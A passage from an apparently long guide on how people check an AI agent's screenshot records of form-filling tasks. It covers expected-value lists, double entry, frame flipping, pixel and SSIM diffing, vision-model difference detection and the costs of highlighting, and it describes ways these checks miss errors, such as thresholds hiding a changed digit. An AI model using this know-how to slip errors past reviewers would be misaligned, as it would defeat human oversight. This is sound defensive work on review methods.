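The participants had no special training. The ballot's length, its design and the position of the changes did not affect how many errors they found, but participants took longer on longer ballots, averaging 57 seconds for 5 contests and 226 seconds for 40. Checking a list of five expected values might therefore take about a minute once the reviewer has found the right frame.

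This task was easier than checking screenshots in several ways. The slate covered every contest on the ballot, and the ballot showed little besides contests, names and parties. On a web page, the reviewer first has to find each field among menus and advertisements. The altered votes also replaced one famous name with another, a much larger difference than an extra letter in an email address. The experiments with account numbers and key fingerprints showed that people miss many more errors when the wrong string closely resembles the right one.

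### Entering values twice

Research on data entry is less favourable to checking by eye. In 2011, Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three methods of typing data from paper sheets into a computer. One group typed the data once, and another typed it once and then compared the screen with the sheets by eye, which is called visual checking. The third group typed everything twice, and the computer flagged mismatched entries.

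Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry, and it was not significantly better than typing the data once. Almost none of the errors were blanks or impossible values, so a program that looked only for those would have missed nearly all of them. Such a program would also miss the wrong quantity in the carton order.

Differences between the tasks may explain why the students did poorly while the voters checked their ballots almost perfectly. The students were checking long runs of their own typing, which people tend to read as they meant it to be. The voters in the 2022 experiment had at most 40 names to check and had been told to look for differences. An expected-value list is short, like a ballot, but many of its values are numbers and strings, like the students' data, so a reviewer's accuracy could lie anywhere between these results.

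Double entry works because an error goes unnoticed only if the person makes the same mistake both times. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the two are independent, both are wrong at most once in 10,000 times:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The computer flags an error unless both entries contain the same wrong value. The person only has to look at the original and decide which entry is right, without having to notice the difference themselves.

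Software can check an agent's work in a similar way. The agent has entered the values in the supplier's form, and someone else has entered them separately in the expected-value list. Software can compare the two and will find the extra "s" in dana.reeves@example.com as easily as a completely different address.

The program should take the values from the page's underlying text where possible. If there are only screenshots, it has to recognise the characters in the image and may misread them. It also needs to treat "14 May" and "05/14" as the same date. An address or account number should match exactly, apart from harmless differences such as spaces.

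A reviewer without such software can still use double entry. They type what frame 9 shows into a second column beside the list, preferably with the expected values hidden, and a spreadsheet formula compares the columns. Typing a value also forces the reviewer to look at it. This would be tedious for every field in a 40-field form, but it takes little time for the few fields that matter.

The benefit depends on the two sets of values being independent. If the reviewer copies the list from the agent's summary, a match shows only that the agent was consistent. If a language model writes the list from the instruction, it may misread the instruction the same way the agent did. The specification checklist in the Magentic-UI studies had a related weakness, because some of its green ticks relied on the agent's reports.

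### When the right value isn't known

A reviewer doesn't always know what a field should contain, whereas voters know whom they want to vote for, and participants in the experiments could read the answer from a slate. Someone checking a colleague's order may have only a one-line instruction, and the agent's task may have been to find the value. In the trophy order described earlier, the reviewer couldn't write down a number without counting the award categories.

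In that case, the reviewer can write down how to work out the value and where to find the information, such as "number of categories in the awards document". They then open the document and count the categories themselves instead of relying on the agent's total. This takes longer than reading a number from a list, and the reviewer can miscount just as the agent did.

A general rule can sometimes replace an exact value. In Bernhard and colleagues' study, 105 people voted for one party throughout, and 15 of them noticed the error on their ballot. Nine of the 15 had a vote switched to another party, and six of those nine said they noticed the error because of the party. A reviewer might likewise write "all flights in the same week" or "every invoice to the same client". But 90 of the 105 voters missed the error, so a rule that the reviewer only keeps in mind offers little protection.

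Instructions also leave choices open. The carton order specifies the quantity, date and recipient, but not the delivery speed or payment method. The list should show which of these the user has left to the agent and any limits, such as "any delivery service under £15". If the reviewer doesn't know whether the user would accept an extra charge, the entry should be a question for the user. Otherwise the reviewer is likely to decide after seeing what the agent chose, when it is easy to find a reason to accept that choice.

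The list can also be wrong. The reviewer might have misread the user's instruction, or the user might have changed their mind since writing it. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check both the screenshot and the list before correcting the order.

A list can't cover every side effect. A line such as "no other items in the basket" would reveal an extra product, but few reviewers checking an order for cartons would think to write "the saved home address is unchanged". Reviewers therefore still need to compare the screenshots with one another.

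## Ways to compare two screenshots

A reviewer can compare two screenshots by flipping between them in the same place on the screen, viewing them side by side or laying one over the other. Software can also mark the differences. The methods differ in how much the reviewer has to remember, and any of them can fail to reveal a changed digit if the screenshots or settings don't suit it.

### Flipping between frames in the same place

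Astronomers long compared photographs of the night sky this way, using the blink comparator, an instrument invented in 1904 by Carl Pulfrich, a physicist at the optical company Carl Zeiss. They photographed the same area on different nights, lined up the two photographs and switched rapidly from one to the other. The stars stayed still, while an asteroid seemed to jump back and forth. Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto with a blink comparator in 1930.

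Flipping directly between frames 4 and 7 of the carton order restores the transient missing from the session record, so the reviewer can see that something has changed without remembering the 12. The reviewer should then stop on each frame and read the value, because people who notice a change often can't name the old item.

The two frames must have the same zoom and line up to the pixel, or the rest of the form will move too. If a new banner pushes the form down by one pixel, every letter on it shifts at each flip. A blank between the frames would hide the change again, and so would a fade, which spreads the change over time.

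A review tool should load both screenshots in advance and swap them when the reviewer presses a key. A key is better than an on-screen button because the reviewer can keep looking at the screenshot while pressing it. Swapping is little use for screenshots of different pages, such as an order form and an order summary, because almost everything differs.

### Flipping compared with side-by-side viewing

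Radiologists often compare a new scan with an old one, but they disagree on how to arrange the two. This disagreement led Poom and Fällmar (2022), in *Spotting the difference between pairs of nearly identical Perlin images*, to test four arrangements on 30 non-radiologists. The test images were cloudy grey patterns that resemble medical scans. The patterns in each pair were identical except for a blob about 2 cm across, too faint to spot without comparing them.

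Each person saw the same 30 pairs in every arrangement. When the images alternated in one place, each appeared for 400 milliseconds. People had 30 seconds to find the difference, then marked where it was. A trial counted as a miss if they ran out of time or marked a spot more than 1 cm from the blob's centre.

| Arrangement | All misses | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| One above the other | 43% | 6% |
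| Side by side | 23% | 7% |
| Flipping, with a 200-millisecond blank | 19% | 2.4% |
| Flipping, with no gap | 0.3% | 0% |

With no gap, people found the blob fastest and missed it in only three of 900 trials. When they located it correctly, they took about six seconds with the blank and about nine with the images apart.

The blank removed most of the benefit of flipping. Flipping with the blank was still faster than side-by-side viewing, but the difference in misses was not statistically significant.

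All participants did the no-gap version last, after seeing the same pairs in the other three arrangements. Practice may have helped a little, but it probably doesn't explain a fall from 19% to 0.3%. The blob's size is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to screenshots. The blob covered about 4% of the image, more than 100 times the share two changed digits cover on a form.

Twelve of the 30 people missed significantly more blobs with the images stacked than side by side. Poom and Fällmar suggest that vertical eye movements are less precise than horizontal ones. If this also holds for screenshots, a session record that shows its frames in one column uses the worst arrangement for comparing them.

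### Side by side and overlaid

When two screenshots are side by side, the reviewer reads a field in one, remembers it while looking across, and compares it with the same field in the other. This is easy for a single field, but checking a whole form takes dozens of these comparisons, and the reviewer may skip some or look at the wrong line.

A reviewer can also say a value such as "12" while looking from one screenshot to the other, which isn't possible with a grey blob. The 23% miss rate therefore probably overstates how hard it is to compare one named field. It is less informative about finding an unknown change on a crowded page.

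Side by side, two frames 1,280 pixels wide need a screen 2,560 pixels wide. On a laptop screen 1,440 pixels wide, each would shrink to 56% of its size, so a digit 12 pixels tall would shrink to less than 7 pixels and be hard to read. Cropping both frames to the part of the form around the field avoids this. Unlike flipping, side-by-side viewing also works when the layouts differ, so it suits comparing an order form with its summary.

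An overlay places one frame on top of the other. With a slider, the reviewer drags a dividing line across the picture. One frame shows to the left of the line and the other to the right, so 12 changes to 21 in place as the line crosses the quantity field. The reviewer has to remember almost nothing, but must drag the line over every field and be looking at the right place as it passes.

If the upper frame is half transparent instead, the reviewer sees both versions at once. Unchanged text looks normal, while the quantity becomes a smudge of overlapping 12 and 21. The smudge shows where to look, but the reviewer may have to separate the frames to read either number. Like flipping, a transparent overlay needs exact alignment, because a small shift makes every word on the page appear twice.

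### How software finds the difference

Software developers use visual regression testing to check that a code change hasn't accidentally altered a program's appearance. A tool takes screenshots of the interface before and after the change and marks the differences, and a developer decides whether they were intended.

For two frames A and B, a basic version works as follows:

1. Align the frames so that the same part of the page has the same coordinates in both.
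2. Subtract the brightness of each pixel in A from that of the matching pixel in B and ignore the sign: D(x, y) = |B(x, y) − A(x, y)|. For colour images, do this for red, green and blue and keep the largest of the three results.
3. Apply a threshold. On a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, a threshold of 30 keeps a change from 40 to 220 and drops one from 200 to 212.
4. Remove noise from text smoothing. Browsers soften the edges of letters with grey pixels, whose shades can change when a letter moves by a fraction of a pixel. Such differences tend to be thin or isolated, so the software deletes marks with few changed neighbours.
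5. Group the remaining pixels into boxes, joining those a few pixels apart so that a changed word gets one box.
6. Discard boxes in regions known to change for harmless reasons, such as a clock or an advertisement.

The noise filter in step 4 can also hide real errors. A decimal point may be only two pixels wide and two high, so a filter that drops every group of fewer than five pixels can remove the only difference between £12.00 and £1200, provided the other digits haven't moved. Step 6 can hide errors too if the layout shifts and the region set aside for an advertisement covers part of the form.

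Liu and colleagues recommend that pages keep their controls in the same place so that agents can find buttons reliably. This would also make the agent's screenshots easier to align and compare.

Developers use these tools mostly to catch layout and style problems. *What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?* (Watanabe, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) classified 189 issues that developers had discussed after such a test. Layout accounted for 39.7% and text for 9.5%. The wording of a text had changed in only five cases, which are the closest match to a wrong value in a form. In another five, people could see little or no difference between the screenshots, so software can flag changes too faint to see.

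These are issues that the tests flagged, so they can't show how many changed words the tests missed. Developers also have an easier task, because they compare two versions of a screen that should look mostly the same, both captured by the tool under controlled conditions. In an agent's session, most of the differences come from the agent doing its job.

### Why a threshold can discard the error

If each digit on the order form is 8 by 12 pixels, a little smaller than in the earlier estimate, changing 12 to 21 alters at most 192 of the frame's 1,024,000 pixels, or about 0.02%.

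Some comparison software can ignore a pair of frames if the share of pixels that changed is below a set limit. In a screenshot of 1,024,000 pixels, a limit of 0.1% is 1,024 pixels. Ten digits of 96 pixels each take up only 960, so the software could ignore the replacement of a whole ten-digit account number.

Lowering the limit for the whole frame would flag harmless changes too. Applying the limit separately to each field that matters is better. If the quantity box measures 60 by 20 pixels, 192 changed pixels are 16% of it.

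Scrolling causes the opposite problem. If the agent scrolls down by 300 pixels, 500 of the 800 pixel rows still show material from the earlier frame, but 300 pixels higher. Subtracting the frames without aligning them first marks almost every line of text as different, although no value has changed.

The software can correct for scrolling between screenshots A and B by trying different vertical shifts and keeping the one that makes the overlapping parts most alike. For a shift of d pixels, it calculates the average of |A(x, y + d) − B(x, y)| over the overlap. If the page scrolled down 300 pixels, the average falls close to zero when d is 300. A menu bar that stays at the top while the page scrolls has to be compared separately. The 300 new rows at the bottom of B have no match in A, so the reviewer has to read them.

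### Structural similarity

Another measure, the structural similarity index or SSIM, compares small windows of the two frames instead of single pixels. Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2004 to judge how good a compressed or distorted image looks. For the same window x in one frame and y in the other, it is:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightness of each window, and σₓ² and σᵧ² measure how much the brightness varies within it. The covariance, σₓᵧ, measures whether light and dark fall in the same places in both. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable when the other terms are near zero. Identical windows score 1.

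SSIM is less sensitive than subtraction to an overall change in brightness. If a whole page darkens by 40 steps, subtraction with a threshold of 30 marks every pixel. In a window whose average falls from 240 to 200, SSIM drops only to about 0.98, because the pattern of light and dark stays the same. Changing the quantity from 12 to 21 alters the pattern, so SSIM falls in the windows over that field.

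But many programs report only the average over the frame, which can hide this fall. With windows of 11 by 11 pixels, there are 1,270 × 790 = 1,003,300 possible positions in the frame. Only 26 × 22 = 572 of them touch the two digits. Even if SSIM fell to 0 in all 572, the average would be about 0.9994. A rule that accepted every pair scoring above 0.99 would pass the wrong order, so the software needs to look for the lowest local scores.

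### Comparing the text

Software that checks the values in a frame against an expected-value list can also compare values between two frames. It finds the label "Quantity" in each frame, takes the value beside it and reports that 12 has become 21. The field can move down the page or appear in a different typeface without causing a false alarm. The software can also compare the order form with the summary, as long as it treats "Deliver on" and "Delivery date" as the same field.

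Current models can read clear text from an image very accurately. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), three fairly small models transcribed pictures of written passages and scored between 98.4% and 99.97% on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording appears in the same order.

A score of 99% could still mean roughly one wrong word in every hundred, and that word could be a quantity. Forms may also be harder than passages because they have small type, boxes and values scattered across the page. Suppose software reads each value correctly 99% of the time and has to read three fields in two frames. If the errors are independent, the chance that it reads all six values correctly is:

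0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94

About 6% of comparisons would include a misreading. Most of these misreadings would cause a false alarm, which the reviewer can rule out by looking at the frames. The software would miss the changed quantity only if it read the same number in both frames, for example by mistaking 21 for 12.

Comparing the text in two screenshots can miss a ticked box, a greyed-out button or a different product photograph, because these changes may not alter any words. The reviewer still needs a visual method to catch them.

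### Asking a model to describe the change

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can describe in a sentence how two screenshots differ. A description such as "the quantity changed from 12 to 21" would save the reviewer from interpreting a coloured box, but only if the model detects the change.

*DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of these models on pairs of web page screenshots at 1280 by 800 pixels. In 3,900 pairs, one property of one element, such as its text, colour or spacing, had been changed. The other 500 pairs were identical. The models were shown both screenshots and asked to list any differences.

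| Model | Changes found | False alarms on identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 0.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4.2% | 0% |

False alarms matter as much as the changes found. InternVL3.5 raised no false alarms, but only because it hardly ever reported a difference. Every model found fewer than 23% of the smallest changes.

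The models found some kinds of change much more often than others. Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of changes to text, more than twice its overall rate, while no model found more than 26.7% of changes to a colour gradient. A gradient is unlikely to matter in an order for cartons, so the overall scores understate how well the models do this job. Even so, a model that misses about three in ten text changes is not reliable enough to be the only check.

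The number of changed pixels didn't predict which kinds of change the models would find (r = −0.08). Text edits altered few pixels but were among the easier changes for the models to find. But people tend to find visually stronger changes sooner, as the experiments with photographs showed, so a model may catch some small text changes that a human reviewer overlooks.

Results could differ for agent sessions, because two frames from a session may have dozens of differences, whereas each altered pair in *DiffSpot* had only one. The models also had to list differences without knowing which ones mattered. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026), which tests models on subtle differences such as a changed number of objects, mostly uses multiple-choice questions, which narrow the search. Asking "What is the quantity in each frame?" may work better than asking "What changed?" because it also narrows the search,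 though neither test shows this for forms. The models in *DiffSpot* date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A model may also treat an important change as noise. Zhang, Le and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 9,906 pairs of web screenshots for training and testing models that describe changes, presented in *Beyond Pixel Diffs*. For pairs with differences a tester would want to ignore, such as tiny shifts in position, the correct answer was "no change". The eleven methods they trained did poorly on dense text and fine detail, but were much better than pixel comparison at ignoring such noise.

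Their list of noise includes updates to "usernames, dates, or counters". Ignoring dates makes sense on a news page, where the date changes every day, but on an order form, a model trained this way might learn to ignore a delivery date that moves from 14 May to 4 May. In the same list, changes to prices and counts are meaningful, so the model might report or dismiss a changed quantity, depending on whether it classified the number as a count or a counter. Anyone using such a tool for review needs to specify which fields always matter.

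### Which frames to pair

A record of ten frames has 45 possible pairs, nine of which are adjacent frames. A record of 200 frames has 19,900 possible pairs, far too many for a person to compare, so the reviewer or the software has to choose which pairs to look at.

Comparing each screenshot with the one before it shows what each action did, but it can miss gradual changes. Suppose software ignores price changes below 1%, and the basket total rises by 0.8% at each of ten page loads. The total ends up 8.3% higher without triggering an alert. A blank or half-loaded frame, such as frame 6 in the carton order, also interrupts the sequence of comparisons.

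The reviewer should therefore also compare the first filled-in form with the form the agent submitted. An agent fills in fields at different times, so the best starting frame is the first one in which each field has a value. The next table compares some possible pairs from the carton order.

| Pair | What the comparison reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Frames 6 and 7, neighbours | The page has finished reloading | The quantity, because frame 6 is mostly blank |
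| Frames 7 and 8, neighbours | The agent has entered a recipient | The quantity, which is 21 in both |
| Frames 4 and 8, first quantity entered and final form | The quantity has gone from 12 to 21 | Whether the new recipient is right |
| Frames 3 and 8, form as opened and final form | The delivery date is still the default | That the quantity was once correct |
| Frames 8 and 9, final form and summary | The values have carried over to the summary | Errors that were already on the form |

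Comparing frames 3 and 8 shows which fields stayed the same. The instruction includes a delivery date, so a date field that the agent never changed is worth checking. Software could list every field that still has its original value for the reviewer to check.

Comparing only the first and last screenshots can miss something that happened in between. If an agent enters the wrong recipient, sends a message and then restores the right address, the form looks the same in both screenshots even though the message went to the wrong person. Comparing each screenshot with the next can reveal this, so a thorough review uses both methods.

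The earlier frame may be the wrong one. In one case that Watanabe and colleagues examined, a test flagged a column whose width had changed, and a developer argued that the new screenshot was correct, not the old one. An agent might also type 21 by mistake and correct it to 12. A comparison would mark the same field as in the carton order, and the reviewer would need the instruction to know which number is correct.

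## Whether highlighting the differences helps

Once software has found where frames 4 and 7 of the carton order differ, it can draw a box around the quantity. This mark, called a difference highlight, makes up for the flicker that the reviewer never saw. The reviewer no longer has to search the form or remember the 12. But a reviewer who relies on the boxes may read the rest of the form less carefully and miss the wrong delivery date, which gets no box because it never changed.

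No published experiment appears to have tested whether highlighting the differences between agent screenshots helps reviewers. The yellow highlights in the Magentic-UI studies marked evidence for an answer rather than changes, and in the third study people missed as many wrong answers with them as without. The best evidence that marking changes helps comes from simulated radar displays, where people watch for aircraft that start to look threatening. Much of the evidence on the drawbacks comes from mammography, where software marks possible cancers on breast X-rays.

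### Listing changes for radar operators

People have trouble finding a change on a radar display even when there is little to search. In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004) had people pick which of eight objects of interest on a naval display had changed. On nearly a third of trials, people needed two or more attempts. On 15% of trials, they picked three wrong objects and then did no better than guessing.

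Paula Durlach, a psychologist at the US Army Research Institute, found that people noticed fewer than half of the icons that changed just as they finished another task. She suggested that the system should tell operators what had changed.

*Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) describes CHEX (Change History EXplicit), a tool that highlights changes. Whenever an aircraft makes a significant change, CHEX adds a row to a table beside the map with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description of the change. When the operator selects a row, CHEX highlights that aircraft on the map.

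In their first experiment, from 2003, students watched either 13 or 40 aircraft and reported the most threatening changes, both while watching and after a minute of mental arithmetic. With an ordinary map, the students correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. A plain list of changes beside the map improved their performance. Adding a red circle around each changed aircraft didn't improve it further, probably because the circles cluttered the map and all looked the same.

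In *Getting Back Up to Speed*, St. John and Smallman (2006) report that people took 29% longer to find critical changes with the circles than with CHEX, which let them sort the list and jump from a row to the aircraft.

### Replaying what happened

Another way to help someone who has looked away is to replay at high speed what they missed. St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, tested this idea on 35 people, divided among five displays. Each person watched about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, with an average of 36 significant changes per scenario. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank for 30 or 120 seconds while the aircraft kept moving. Participants had to report which aircraft had changed and what had changed about it.

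| Display | What it added to the map | Significant changes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 60% |
| Basic replay | A button that replayed events since the last interruption at 20 times normal speed | 60% |
| Marked replay | The same, with a red triangle on each aircraft as it changed | Nearly 80% |
| Markers alone | Red triangles that stayed until the person reported the change | Few misses, but no percentage given |
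| CHEX | The table of changes | 100% |

Basic replay didn't help people find more changes, and it slowed them down. With basic replay, people took an average of 32 seconds to report a change that happened during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds with the baseline map and 10 with CHEX. They still liked the replay button. They pressed it more than 30 times per scenario, although there were only five interruptions, and they used it as much in the last scenario as in the first.

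Paging through a session record resembles basic replay, because both show the events again in order and leave the viewer to spot what changed. The result suggests that a second, faster pass through the frames may add little unless the reviewer knows what to look for. Unlike basic replay, Sidekick's replay in the spreadsheet study came with a summary.

With the markers alone, people noticed that an aircraft had changed, but they made more mistakes than with any other display in saying what had changed. St. John and colleagues think people were often guessing, since the map showed only the aircraft's present state. Similarly, a box around "21" on an order form would show a reviewer that the quantity had changed, but not that it used to be 12. A label such as "was 12" beside the box would fix this.

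CHEX's perfect score should be treated with some caution because only about seven people used each display and the researchers were testing their own tool. The software also detected every significant change without error, and people only had to report the changes it listed. Someone checking an order would also have to decide for themselves whether a listed change is wrong.

### The same list with more work to do

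A group at Université Laval in Quebec, including François Vachon and Sébastien Tremblay, tested whether CHEX would still help people who had other tasks to do. In *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016), 51 students defended a simulated ship. They had to classify each aircraft as hostile, uncertain or non-hostile, judge how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and fire missiles at them. They also had to notice when an aircraft they had already classified turned hostile. About half the students had CHEX beside the radar.

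The students missed 14.9% of the critical changes with CHEX and 13.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With CHEX, hostile aircraft hit the ship more often, and the students rated their mental load at 7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.3 without it. They spent only 2.4% of their time looking at the CHEX table.

Eye tracking showed that students with CHEX were more likely to look at a changed aircraft, or its entry in the table, and still fail to respond. The table may have taken up extra attention, since it gave them one more thing to read when they were already busy. It also listed every change, and 25 of the 33 changes in each scenario didn't matter.

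In a second experiment, Vallières and colleagues removed the other duties and asked 39 students only to report critical changes. CHEX greatly reduced misses, made the students faster and lowered their mental load. Its table still mixed critical changes with harmless ones, so the harmless entries can't by themselves explain why CHEX failed in the first experiment. This time the students had time to use the table, and they spent 11.5% of the session looking at it.

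The second experiment is probably the closest published test to reviewing screenshots with difference highlights. The students had to look up each changed aircraft's threat status to decide whether the change mattered, much as a reviewer would check a highlighted field against the instruction. A reviewer checking one finished order has time to do this, but someone who checks an agent's work between other jobs is more like the students defending the ship.

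The same group tested whether a table of changes helps people recover from interruptions in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015). Students returned to the ship task after 24 seconds of answering questions. Those with the table took 2.57 seconds to make their first move, compared with 2.15 seconds for those without, and they reported a higher mental load. But no aircraft turned hostile during the interruption or within 20 seconds before or after it, so the table had no critical change to show and little chance to help. The 0.4-second delay, which can matter to someone defending a ship, would hardly matter to someone reading screenshots.

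The benefits of a change list also depend on what researchers measure. Hodgetts and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vachon and colleagues in which a simplified version of CHEX helped people better understand what was happening around the ship and judge more accurately how well they understood it.

### Afterglow and animation

Interface designers have tried to show a change on the object that changed. *Phosphor* (Baudisch, Tan and colleagues, 2006) gave sliders, checkboxes and menus an afterglow. When someone drags a volume slider to zero, the knob moves at once but leaves a green streak from its old position. When a drop-down menu changes from 1 to 2, the old value stays visible for a few seconds beside the new one.

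In their first study, people did a simulated collaboration task faster when the controls left an afterglow. In the second, people performed about as well with afterglow as with animated transitions, or better. Users have to wait for an animation to finish, but they can keep working while an afterglow fades. Both studies measured how well people did the task, so they don't show how many changes people would miss when checking a record.

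Animation can also help people follow changes in text. Fanny Chevalier and colleagues built Diffamation, a system that smoothly moves and resizes words as a document goes from one revision to the next. In 2010 they reported that people tracked changes more effectively this way than by flipping between the revisions. Inserting a sentence moves everything below it, so a direct flip makes most of the page jump. Animation is less necessary for a form whose fields stay in place.

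*Mnemonic rendering* (2006), a design from the same year as Phosphor, deals with changes that happen out of sight. Each pixel stores its colour changes while something covers it and plays them back when the user can see it again. The equivalent for a session record would be to show "12 → 21" in frame 7, when the quantity field first reappears.

Afterglow needs careful design because it takes up space. Baudisch and colleagues limited clutter by making the marks for menus simpler than a realistic trail. In a screenshot, the mark could stay until the reviewer dismissed it, but a form with 20 changed fields would then show 20 old values, some covering text the reviewer needs to read.

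St. John and Smallman describe this as a trade-off between clutter and easy access. CHEX keeps the map clear by putting the changes in a table to one side, so the operator has to select a row to see where a change happened. In a different task, mission supervision, they found that people returning from an interruption did better when new messages appeared directly on the map and only the older ones stayed hidden. They suggest that clutter is worth accepting when the person's main job is catching up on changes. That is also a reviewer's main job, so marking the newest changes on the frame and listing the others beside it may work well.

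### What happens to unmarked errors

CHEX never overlooked an important change, so the radar studies provide little evidence about software that does. Research on mammography covers such software. Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a breast X-ray that may contain a cancer, but it sometimes marks healthy tissue or misses a cancer.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), students with no medical training searched 1,000 X-rays in each condition. Kunar had inserted a cancer into 100 of them. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these, marked the wrong place in 20 and was absent from the other 20. Boxes also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy X-rays, so only 60 of the 305 boxes, or about one in five, surrounded a cancer.

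Earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues used similar boxes. People found more cancers when the box was in the right place than they did without any boxes, but they overlooked far more when it was in the wrong place or missing. Kunar and colleagues attribute these misses to over-reliance, in which people let the software's marks replace their own search.

Trafton Drew, who led the study with the gorilla in the lung scans, and colleagues found a similar effect in a simpler task, in which people looked for a letter T among many Ls. A wrong mark did more harm when Ts were rare, which is a concern for anyone checking an agent that rarely makes mistakes. The harm was smaller when people had to click on an area to see the software's assessment of it.

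According to Kunar, computer-aided detection has done little to help doctors find more cancers in clinics, despite an estimated cost of more than $400 million a year. One reason may be that developers tested it on collections of X-rays with far more cancers than a clinic sees.

Marks can also interfere with what the viewer sees. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) note that a mark drawn on an X-ray attracts attention and covers some of the tissue. They tested software that put a message beside the image instead. On an order form, a thick box could hide a decimal point or the last letter of an email address, so a mark should sit around or beside the value.

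Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) note in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked. A reviewer who reads only the marked fields on a form can therefore believe they have read the whole form, when several fields are marked.

These findings may not fully apply to agent records. A cancer can look like a faint smudge on healthy tissue, while a wrong quantity is easy to read once the reviewer looks at it. The students also had no list of places to check, whereas a reviewer with a list of expected values has a reason to read unmarked fields. It is unknown how much highlighting reduces detection of unmarked errors in agent records.

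### How many errors the software has to mark

Because highlights can raise detection of marked errors and lower detection of unmarked ones, their overall effect depends on how many errors the software marks. The following rates are invented to show the calculation:

- Without highlights, a reviewer finds 60% of errors.
- With highlights, the reviewer finds 90% of marked errors.
- With highlights, the reviewer finds 40% of unmarked errors.

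If the software marks a share h of all errors, the reviewer finds:

0.9h + 0.4(1 − h) = 0.4 + 0.5h

Highlights help only if the software marks more than 40% of errors. Below that, the reviewer finds fewer than the 60% they would find without highlights. The reviewer finds 50% of errors if the software marks 20%, and 80% if it marks 80%.

More generally, if the detection rates are u without highlights, m for marked errors and n for unmarked errors, the break-even share is:

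h = (u − n) / (m − n)

The break-even share depends heavily on how much the reviewer relaxes. If the reviewer still finds 60% of unmarked errors, as they would without highlights, the break-even share is zero and any correct mark is a gain. If the reviewer finds only 20% of unmarked errors, the software must mark at least 57% of errors to avoid doing harm. An organisation that wants to use highlights therefore needs to measure both how many errors the software marks and how well its reviewers find the unmarked ones.

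### What false marks do to the calculation

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer inspects every mark. A false mark highlights a change that doesn't matter, such as one in a clock or an advertisement. If there are many false marks, the reviewer may run out of time or patience before reaching the mark on the quantity.

Suppose the reviewer inspects a share q of the marks, in no particular order, and treats the others as if they weren't there. A marked error that the reviewer doesn't inspect then has the same 40% chance of detection as an unmarked one. The reviewer finds:

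0.4 + 0.5qh

Highlights now help only if q × h is above 0.4. If the reviewer inspects half of the marks, the software has to mark more than 80% of errors. If the reviewer inspects 40% of them or fewer, highlights can't help even if the software marks every error.

This can make more sensitive software worse. In the next table, the reviewer has time to inspect 20 marks.

| | No highlights | Cautious software | Sensitive software |
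|---|---|---|---|
| Marks in the record | 0 | 15 | 50 |
| Share of errors marked (h) | – | 60% | 90% |
| Share of marks inspected (q) | – | 100% | 40% |
| Errors found | 60% | 70% | 58% |

The sensitive software marks many more of the errors, but the reviewer finds fewer errors than with no highlights. If the software listed the marks in order of importance, with quantities and recipients first, the reviewer could use the 20 inspections on the marks most likely to matter. Vallières and colleagues suggest a similar ordering for CHEX.

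The example treats time as the limit, but false marks might also reduce the reviewer's trust, as repeated false fire alarms do. The radar studies provide only weak evidence for this. If the harmless entries in CHEX had put the students off, the students should have looked at the table less as the session went on, and they didn't. Vallières and colleagues think the students neglected the table because they were busy. The sessions lasted about an hour, though, and someone who reviews agent records every day might gradually lose interest in marks that are nearly always harmless.

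False marks can also lead reviewers to reject correct work. Patterson and Kunar note that people using computer-aided detection report more cancers that aren't there when the software is wrong. A reviewer who sees a box around a correct delivery charge might likewise send the order back. This wastes time but usually does less harm than approving an order for the wrong goods.

### Why a changed value isn't necessarily a wrong one

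Even if software highlighted every change between two screenshots and ignored clocks and advertisements, a reviewer would still need the instruction given to the agent to tell which screenshot is right.

In the carton order, the software would mark the three fields as follows:

| Field | What the software compares | Highlight | What the reviewer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 12 in frame 4, 21 in frame 7 | Yes | Check which number the user wanted |
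| Recipient | Empty in frame 7, dana.reeves@example.com in frame 8 | Yes | Compare the address with the instruction, letter by letter |
| Delivery date | 4 May in every frame that shows it | No | Think of checking the date without a prompt |

The highlight is most useful for the quantity. A reviewer who sees "12 → 21" has reason to be suspicious, because nothing in the instruction called for the number to change after the agent entered it.

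The recipient field gets the same box as it would if the agent had typed dana.reeve@example.com. The box could even reassure a reviewer who takes it to mean that the agent filled in the field as planned.

The date has no highlight, and when other fields on the form have boxes around them, the reviewer may think it can be skipped. With the invented rates, the chance of catching it falls from 60% to 40%.

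At the same rates, most of the overall benefit of highlighting depends on whether the box around the recipient helps. Without highlights, the reviewer can expect to find 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 of the three errors. With highlights on the quantity and the recipient, the expected number is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. But if the box around the recipient leaves the chance of catching that error at 60%, the expected number is only 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.9. Highlighting would then add just 0.1 to the expected number, while making the wrong date harder to catch.

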